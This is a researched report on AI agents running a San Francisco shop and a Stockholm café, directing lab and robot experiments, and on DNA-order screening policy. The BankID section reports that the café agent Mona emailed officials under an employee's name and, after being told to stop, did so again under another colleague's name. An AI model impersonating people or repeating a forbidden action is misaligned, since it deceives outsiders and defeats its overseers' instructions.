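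Reports of the losses conflict. The Hustle says the shop was "down $62k" after four months. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a blog post drawing on an article in TIME, says that $61,186 of the original $100,000 was left after five months, a loss of $38,814. Since $62,000 and $61,186 are so close, somebody has probably confused the amount lost with the amount remaining. The $61,186 balance is more exact, so it looks more like a number from the accounts. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, so if the balance is right, sales must have covered nearly all the stock and wages, or Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills from another account.

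Either way, the shop had made no profit by mid-August. A reporter from the local news site SFGate visited in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes the visit in its headline, which says the shop had no customers and nothing useful, and was "losing money fast".

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's 13th day, acknowledges part of the problem, saying that some customers came only out of curiosity about the AI and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. The post also reports rising revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club. The problem evidently persisted. Plenty of human owners have failed with gift shops too, and without a similar shop run by a person on the same street for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss is Luna's fault.

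### The dismissal

In the summer of 2026, Luna decided to fire an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Andon Labs announced this in August as the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human.

Luna had written a rule about lateness months earlier. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), under the handbook three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But Luna had lost track of the handbook, which Andon Labs says "disappeared" from its memory. LobsterBlog reports that Luna answered "no worries" all 27 times that staff were late. Stan gives a less one-sided account, in which Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months but did nothing that affected the employee's contract.

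The employee seems to have noticed how little Luna could do. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card and bought them even though Luna first agreed and then withdrew its approval. Another time, the employee said they were going to a store while nobody else was minding the shop, and Luna replied "STOP". A manager who was physically present could have asked for the card back or blocked the doorway.

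Andon Labs eventually intervened, asking Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the guidelines and recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed and approved the recommendation. Luna advised delivering the news in a conversation, so a person spoke to the employee.

The claim that an AI fired someone is therefore about half true. Luna weighed the record and reached its own conclusion, but the company had asked it a leading question, like the hint that sent GPT-4 back to its TaskRabbit worker. Asking whether someone is the right fit invites a bigger decision than a written warning, which was the handbook's first step. A manager who had only been reminded of the handbook might have stopped there. The human review was also a weaker check than it sounds, because the reviewers worked for the company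 that had just raised the question.

Andon Labs replayed the situation with other AI models and reported that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This is some evidence that stronger models make firmer managers, but it covers only one decision. If the replays included the leading question, they show how readily each model follows a hint, not whether it would have acted unprompted.

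Stan reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but The Star reports that it was the more powerful Claude Opus 4.8. Both reports date from August. One may be wrong, or Andon Labs may have changed the model after the shop opened and one reporter had the older information.

Petersson thought the case did not show that the AI was cruel, since a human boss would have fired this person much sooner. But Petersson warned that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. For now, carelessness seems the more immediate problem. After losing one unreliable worker, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

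### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, a couple of weeks after the San Francisco shop. Its manager is an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* gives the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details by itself.

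Mona started well. It read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, and advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed. It turned down applicants without enough experience of speciality coffee and hired two baristas, whom it manages at all hours through Slack. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also credits Mona with two clever deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers so that other people could have free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

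Mona had trouble with the daily running of a kitchen it had never seen. In the first week of stocking up, it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones, which were no use in fresh sandwiches. The staff set up a shelf called the "Hall of Shame" to show customers Mona's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk.

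Mona also timed its orders badly. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders elsewhere. A barista had to come in on a day off to receive one delivery at five in the morning. The café had too much bread on some days and none on others, when the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees.

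Hanna Petersson, who works for Andon Labs, blamed the repeat orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" it, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Much the same happened with Luna's handbook. In principle, both agents could have looked up what they had forgotten, since an order leaves a receipt. But Mona can learn how many napkins are left only from somebody who checks the cupboard.

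The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks. If the voucher and pastry deals both fell within those two weeks, they made up more than a quarter of the total. By mid-May, total sales had passed $5,700 and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of more than $21,000, according to an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah. PYMNTS reported that business had "boomed", while Landymore wrote that Mona was driving the café out of business.

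Needless supplies can't be the main reason for the missing money, though Landymore blames them. The budget had fallen by about $16,000, and the Associated Press noted that much of that was one-time setup costs. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the budget, it accounts for four-fifths of the fall, and a tenant may get a deposit back. Napkins and gloves are cheap, so they are better evidence of Mona's poor memory than of where the money went.

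By the autumn, the lack of customers was a bigger problem than the gloves. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, published on 12 November, that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days. Its listed opening hours are 11:00 to 17:00, so this is less than one purchase every 36 minutes. On many days the fees for running the AI model match or exceed the takings, which leaves nothing for coffee beans, rent or baristas. An AI manager might still be as cheap as expected in a busy chain.

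### BankID and borrowed names

Mona also had to deal with Swedish officials, which often requires logging in with BankID, a digital identity system that nearly all Swedish adults use. Banks issue BankIDs to individuals after checking their identity. Mona cannot get one, so a person has to log in to reach any form that requires BankID, even if Mona could fill it in.

Andon Labs' own post about the café, quoted by Willison (2026), describes an exception in which Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website "which didn't require BankID". Mona attached a sketch of the seating that it had generated, although it had never seen the street outside. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

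Mona could submit the application without an employee because the form required no identity check. With a BankID login, an employee would have had to submit it, and anyone who worked at the café could have seen that the sketch was wrong. Instead, a police official was the first person in a position to notice. An identity check can therefore add human review, but only if the person logging in reads the form.

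BankID can also fail when the person logging in has been deceived. Fortune (2024) describes a 20-year-old woman selling clothes through a second-hand app who got a message asking her to verify her details. The link opened BankID, she complied, and a thief robbed her. The check can confirm whose BankID is in use even if its owner doesn't understand what is happening. To get past the check, an agent would need a willing employee or somebody it could fool.

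Email has no such check. Mona wrote to the officials who handle alcohol licences in the name of an Andon Labs employee, expecting them to answer a human faster. Someone told Mona to stop, but it then wrote under another colleague's name. It may have forgotten the instruction, as it forgot the napkins, or thought it applied only to the first colleague. Either way, telling an agent not to do something may not be enough to prevent it. A login that required the colleague's own BankID would have been a stronger barrier.

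The software developer Simon Willison objects to the experiment because it wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part, including the police official with the sketch and the suppliers who got emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona tried to undo an order. He thinks a person should approve anything an agent sends out that affects others. In The Express Tribune (2026), Hanna Petersson argues that AI will become a big part of working life, and that it is better to find out what ethical questions arise before that happens. That is a reasonable argument for running the café, but it doesn't justify sending an official an email under a false name, since a colleague could have read it first and learned the same thing about Mona.

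### Why the staff could say no

The baristas contributed much that was not in their job descriptions. They knew what the oven would do to an egg, and they decided what to take off the menu when the bread didn't arrive. They told Mona when it was wrong, then displayed the evidence on a shelf for customers to see. A stranger hired for a single errand could have done little of this, because they would not have seen every order or remembered the previous week's.

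Regular staff are therefore better placed than taskers to check an agent, at least in that they know what their work is for. The workers at these two sites also had unusually little to lose by disagreeing, because Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company has said that nobody's livelihood depends "on an AI's judgment alone", though for the San Francisco shop it added "For now." A barista whose wages or hours depended on Mona might be less willing to take part in the Hall of Shame.

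Andon Labs also did everything that requires a legal person, signing the leases, putting up the money and backing the employment contracts. *When Your Boss Is a Bot*, in The Northern Voices, reports that the café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator. Luna told Sherwood News, for *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, that Andon Labs fully owns the San Francisco shop. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked on PBS who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Whatever the law's answer, an injured customer would at least have a company to pursue.

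In June, Lukas Petersson said that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. His account is the only evidence for this, and he did not say what the inspectors looked at. If the café did pass, it did so with a human-run company as the employer. That is good news for the baristas, but little evidence of how an agent would fare without such a company.

Petersson expects agents to need less of this support before long. He estimated that AI is zero years from replacing the people who run a vending machine business, two years for a company like Walmart and five for health care. He attributed the delays to regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world. The office vending machine gives the first estimate some support, but the second is hard to reconcile with a café that still sells fewer than ten items on most days, even if models improve.

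Other businesses may soon provide more evidence, because Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening its platform to outside users. The company chose to guarantee its own workers' pay and to review Luna's decision to fire one of them, but an owner trying to make money may choose differently.

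## Laboratories where AI plans the experiments

The baristas in Stockholm knew better than Mona what a high-speed oven would do to an egg. Biologists rely on far more such knowledge, such as how a healthy dish of cells looks. Much of it is hard to put into words, and researchers call it tacit knowledge. An AI model can describe a laboratory procedure correctly and still need someone with practised hands, or a very precise machine, to carry it out.

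Laboratories also depend on suppliers. They buy enzymes, cells and custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and a company can turn a customer down.

### Experiments that people carried out

In 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine procedure in which scientists join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to copy the result. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), the companies chose a harmless test system and set the goal of getting more correct copies from the same amount of DNA. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining step at a time. Scientists tried them and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used the best ones to plan the next round. After five rounds it had proposed 44 reactions.

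The scientists gave GPT-5 no advice beyond answering its questions. They postponed reactions when they lacked the ingredients, but otherwise followed the model's proposals. They were still well placed to notice anything alarming, because they had to carry out every protocol themselves.

The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard one. Most of this came from a simple change to how the scientists prepared the bacteria, which accounted for a 36-fold gain. GPT-5 had suggested this change outside the five rounds, in a single batch of 13 ideas, without seeing any results. The improved joining step accounted for a 2.6-fold gain. The 79-fold figure is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 had a useful idea, but weaker evidence that it learned much from experiments. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes.

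Red Queen Bio also worked with the company Robot on Rails on a robot that could follow a protocol written in plain English. The robot tested one of GPT-5's early improvements against the standard procedure and measured a 2.13-fold gain, close to the 2.39-fold gain that people got. But it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did, which hardly matters for comparing two procedures but is a serious drawback for anyone who needs the product.

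### An automated laboratory in Boston

In a second project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments that customers specify through software. The companies again set the goal, which was to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells.

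GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and a program checked that each plan was complete and that the laboratory could carry it out. Robotic arms and a track then moved plastic plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the protein. GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

The two published accounts give different figures for the project's size. Smith, Wong and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580 plates. Even the smaller count averages about 160 new mixtures a day.

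| | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo Bioworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | People | People |
| Who checked the plans | The scientists who carried them out | A program that tested whether the laboratory could run them |
| What machines did | Very little, apart from the separate robot test | Dispensed, incubated and measured |
| What people did | Every experiment in the main study | Prepared and loaded materials, solved problems, ran some tests by hand |
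| Protocols or mixtures tested | 57 | At least 29,527 |

Smith and colleagues describe the human work as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but they also report several other tasks. After GPT-5 flagged that repeats of the same mixture gave very different results, the staff reformulated several ingredients and tested them by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested. Halfway through, they improved the cell extract and switched to another DNA template.

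The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 another team had reported. The results improved sharply in the fourth round, but the cause is unclear because several things had changed at once. GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis software and the other team's paper, and Ginkgo's staff had improved the extract and the template.

The $422 figure also comes from reactions that, according to Smith and colleagues, their staff ran by hand in small tubes. The same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein in the tiny wells of the automated plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. Another mixture did better in the plates, yielding nearly three times the best result previously reported for plates of that kind. OpenAI acknowledges that the project covered only one protein and that people had to oversee improvements to the procedure and handle the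 ingredients.

In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that writes programs for a robot arm and checks each step with the laboratory's own instruments. They tested it on five tasks that included handling liquids, heating and electrical measurements. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports on laboratories that run around the clock, where students make some repairs remotely. Since these repairs don't require anyone to be there, an agent might eventually make them too.

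Besides lacking hands, agents seem to have trouble choosing experiments. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the company Gamow Labs took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked agents what to do next. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had actually decided, so an agent may have lost marks for an equally sensible choice. Even so, the agents interpreted past experiments much better than they chose new ones. OpenAI's two projects mostly avoided this weakness, because people had already picked the problem and GPT-5 could judge its results by a single number.

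### A trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's projects relied on professional laboratory staff, but an agent that recruited a stranger online might get someone who had never done lab work. The best evidence on how much AI can help such a person comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All had ordinary internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had no access to these models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety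 training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials to use.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers chose them to represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their main measure was how many people completed the middle three.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than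 in the internet group.

The trial had too few successes to measure the effect of AI precisely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with anything from AI making success a quarter as likely to making it more than twice as likely. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those models therefore seem likely to provide a modest benefit, but not a very large one.

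A member of the team, writing for METR (2026), says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. But the author warns that a trial like this may underestimate what AI can do, because it partly measures how well people use AI. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

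The trial cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. The author recommends running such trials about twice a year. Without a repeat, the results cover models that are now more than a year out of date.

The closest thing to an update is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It re-examines the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting bench work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, so poor manual skill appeared to be the main problem.

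The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41 per cent of those 29, about twice the 21 per cent in the original count. Much of the failure therefore came before the bench work, often after bad advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

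The 41 per cent figure could be too optimistic. People who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench, and those with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one. Newer models may stop giving bad advice, but users could still spill samples. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, and concludes that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work.

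Specialists disagree about how much protection the remaining skill gap offers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the authorities should not rely on a would-be attacker's inexperience. The trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, many more than the researchers had expected. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the three main tasks, even with a free laboratory and eight weeks of paid time.

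Two features of the trial limit what it can show about agents. First, the participants decided what to do and asked the AI for help when they wanted it, whereas an agent in charge would plan the work and tell the novice what to do next. Second, the organisers supplied all the equipment and materials, so nobody had to get an order past a supplier's checks. Those checks matter more if an agent could pay a trained technician instead of using a novice, because lack of skill would then be a much weaker barrier.

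### Who has to screen orders for DNA

Many biologists order custom-made DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. They also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the order.

Unlike most errands on RentAHuman, a DNA order can itself show signs of danger. Checking the customer helps less when an agent orders through its principal's account, because the principal may be a respectable laboratory that doesn't know what its agent is buying. In that case, only checking the sequence would help.

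From 2010, the United States relied on voluntary guidance for nucleic acid screening, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House published a screening framework. Under it, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the government published a new policy 18 months later, on 5 November 2026.

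Under the new policy, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. To gain approval, a supplier must verify its customers and screen their orders. These details come from *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last takes effect in October 2027. In *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program advises laboratories to start preparing before the purchasing deadlines arrive.

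The duty falls only on buyers with federal money, so a supplier with no such customers can ignore the policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable for federally funded science and asks Congress to cover the rest. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would do so by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

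Mandatory screening has support from companies it would affect. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter in June calling for a legal requirement. A manufacturer that already screens has a reason to want its competitors to bear the same cost.

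Europe has moved more slowly towards a binding rule. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as the American advocacy group ARI (2026) notes, but the law won't bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may meanwhile lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

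Figures for how many suppliers screen today are harder to find than targets. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). The present share is probably lower, but the target doesn't show by how much. The target is also a share of companies, so a small firm counts the same as a large one. For the quality of screening, Sentinel Bio wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep information about individual suppliers vague enough that criminals can't easily find a lax one.

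Critics of the new American policy mostly welcome it but think it covers too little. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told Science that it would make misuse harder, but that it leaves out privately funded buyers and is vague in places. He hopes suppliers will decide to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. She sees screening as one measure among many and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

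Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the wording. 王 reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for it but has little time and not enough money. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the funds. If nobody has time to test a supplier's screening, approving the supplier will do little to show that the screening works.

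### Customer checks at remote laboratories

A cloud laboratory learns more about a customer's work than a DNA supplier does, because the customer has to send it the whole experiment. It also knows which materials the experiment uses and what the results were. Its staff can refuse to load a plate if something looks wrong.

The American policy, at least as 王 describes it, regulates the purchase of DNA and of the machines that make it. A cloud laboratory with federal funding would have to buy its DNA from an approved supplier, but this rule would not require it to check its own customers or ask what their experiments are for. Screening of customers and experiments therefore depends largely on what each laboratory chooses to ask.

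Checks on an AI's plans don't necessarily test for safety. In the Ginkgo project, a program tested whether GPT-5's plans followed the required format and whether the machines could carry them out. It also limited GPT-5 to a list of permitted ingredients. This was a real restriction because people controlled the list, but they added ingredients that GPT-5 requested, and a program that checks volumes and plate layouts can't detect a harmful purpose. That hardly mattered in this project because everybody knew the goal, but it would matter more for an order from an unfamiliar customer.

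Automation also removes the chance for a person to consider each experiment while carrying it out, a check that nobody had to design. At Red Queen Bio, a scientist handled every reaction that GPT-5 proposed. At Ginkgo, somebody loaded the materials, but no one could have thought carefully about 160 new mixtures a day. A cloud laboratory could make up for this by reviewing the customer and the purpose before running the first plate, and again whenever an agent asks for a new ingredient. Ginkgo's staff already had to stop when an agent asked for a new ingredient, because they had to buy it.

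## Robots, and people guided step by step

Ginkgo's robots moved identical plastic plates along a fixed track, in a room that engineers had laid out for them. Most physical work happens in places that weren't set up for robots, such as kitchens and boiler rooms, and an AI agent working there still needs someone who knows the trade. The AI could instead supply that knowledge itself and direct either a robot that can handle unfamiliar surroundings or an untrained person who follows its instructions one step at a time. The untrained person already has working hands, but may object to the instructions.

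### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in August 2025 in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in a warehouse with two robot dogs. The organisers split them at random into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had to make its robot bring back a beach ball. They began with the manufacturer's controller, then steered the robot with software they had written themselves, and finally tried to write a program that would let the robot fetch the ball on its own.

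The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

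The experiment compared only one team with Claude and one without, so it gives at most a rough idea of Claude's value. The team with Claude also nearly caused a collision when it told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. People made this mistake, but an agent could make it too, and it could not grab the robot from a distance.

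In 2025 Claude could not connect to the robot without human help. In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, most of the same tasks to do alone. It took less than ten minutes, on average, to finish four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the opening prompt and approved the model's commands. The researcher could have stopped the robot but probably had no time to study the code, since Claude wrote about a thousand lines and finished all five of its tasks in about 12 minutes.

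Claude still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using the handheld controller had kept control by watching the ball drift and correcting the robot's next movement. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot could do it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could write such a program too, with more time and better supporting software.

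### Passing the butter

A robot that works among people also has to understand what they want. Some robot makers divide control between a language model, which decides what to do next, and a second model, which turns the decision into joint movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model alone by using a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, which needed only simple commands such as "drive", "take a photo" or "send a message".

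The researchers, from Andon Labs, set six tasks based on delivering butter to somebody. Six models tried each task five times. Three people also tried the tasks, giving the robot the same commands through a web page. They did not know the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
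| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, people averaged 95 per cent and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent. The people saw the building only through the robot's camera, but they had a lifetime's experience of other people and of stairs. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charger six seconds later. Another model spotted some stairs and drove closer to photograph them as a warning, and the robot fell over the edge.

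These scores are more than a year old, and later models may do much better. The second-best model in the table was Claude Opus 4.1, the model that could not connect to the robot dog by itself.

### How many robots are at work

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Most are machines, such as mechanical arms, that repeat a programmed movement. Companies also bought almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Machines like these don't need anyone to steer them, but they work best where the task hardly changes.

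Humanoid robots could in principle go wherever people work, and sales are growing fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports another 16,000 in the third quarter. No count is exact, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists first-half estimates of 19,100 worldwide and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

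Most of these robots do not do the jobs that an agent would need a worker for. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, which together make about 4,000 robots. IDC (2026), a market research firm, counted over 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, with more than 85 per cent used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. That left fewer than 2,700 for everything else, which fits an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that the number actually working was in the low thousands.

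Zhou's estimate appears in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which also examines the accounts of Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids. In the first half of 2026, Agility had revenue of $174,362, sold no robots and had three at its flagship customer. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics and Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

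Chinese factories seem to be further ahead. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, already work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, has raised its 2026 shipment target for Walker S humanoids to 5,000, up from 2,000–3,000. But the International Federation of Robotics does not expect mass adoption of humanoids as general factory or household helpers in the near or medium term.

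It is unclear how many of these robots have a person steering them, partly because makers often don't mention it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten promotional videos. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting by itself, and five gave no indication either way. None disclosed that a person was in control. Remote control is common enough to be a business. According to International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026), the San Francisco start-up Aktoria Robotics supplies operators who take over when a robot cannot manage a task.

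Other people steer robots to train them. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee so that it may eventually pour coffee without him.

### People as the robots

In *Teleoperated Humans* (2026), the programmer Jeff Kaufman expects computers to direct people long before robots can do most physical work. He compares this to satellite navigation, where the software chooses the route and the driver handles the car. Many movements are easy for people but hard for robots, and a person can also register an account or sign a form, which an AI cannot legally do.

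Kaufman's main example is an app he wanted to sell in Apple's Mac App Store. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to walk him through submitting it. Claude worked out what Apple required, changed the app to comply, and told Kaufman which web pages to open and which buttons to click. Kaufman registered as a developer, recorded a video of himself whistling into the app, and tidied its description. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt, which Kaufman doubts he could have managed alone. He describes the work as fairly mindless. He didn't try to learn the process and followed along just closely enough to avoid doing anything stupid.

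Kaufman expects change to come first to jobs that involve simple movements and loose timing and pay well for knowledge, such as those of electricians, mechanics, inspectors and healthcare technicians. A novice could wear glasses with a built-in camera so that the AI can see the work and explain the next step. Kaufman expects heating and air-conditioning repair to change first because its technicians typically need no licence, then electrical work, which does require one, and finally surgery, which is heavily regulated and leaves no time to wait for instructions. If novices could do 90 per cent of a job, a few professionals could handle the rest.

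The App Store is an easy test of this idea because Kaufman already knew how to program, nearly all the work took place on a computer, and an Apple reviewer checked the result before customers could buy it. A mistake would have delayed him by a few days. A novice who leaves a wire loose behind a socket may see the light come on and go home, but the wire could start a fire months later.

An AI watching through a camera might catch the loose wire, but it cannot feel whether a screw is tight. It can ask, but a novice may not know what "tight" feels like or realize that a faint smell of burning is worth mentioning. Kaufman points out that electricians learn mostly as apprentices, with an expert looking over their shoulder. Unlike the AI, that expert can also take the screwdriver, and an apprenticeship usually lasts years. Having an AI to ask was not enough for most novices in the Massachusetts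 laboratory trial.

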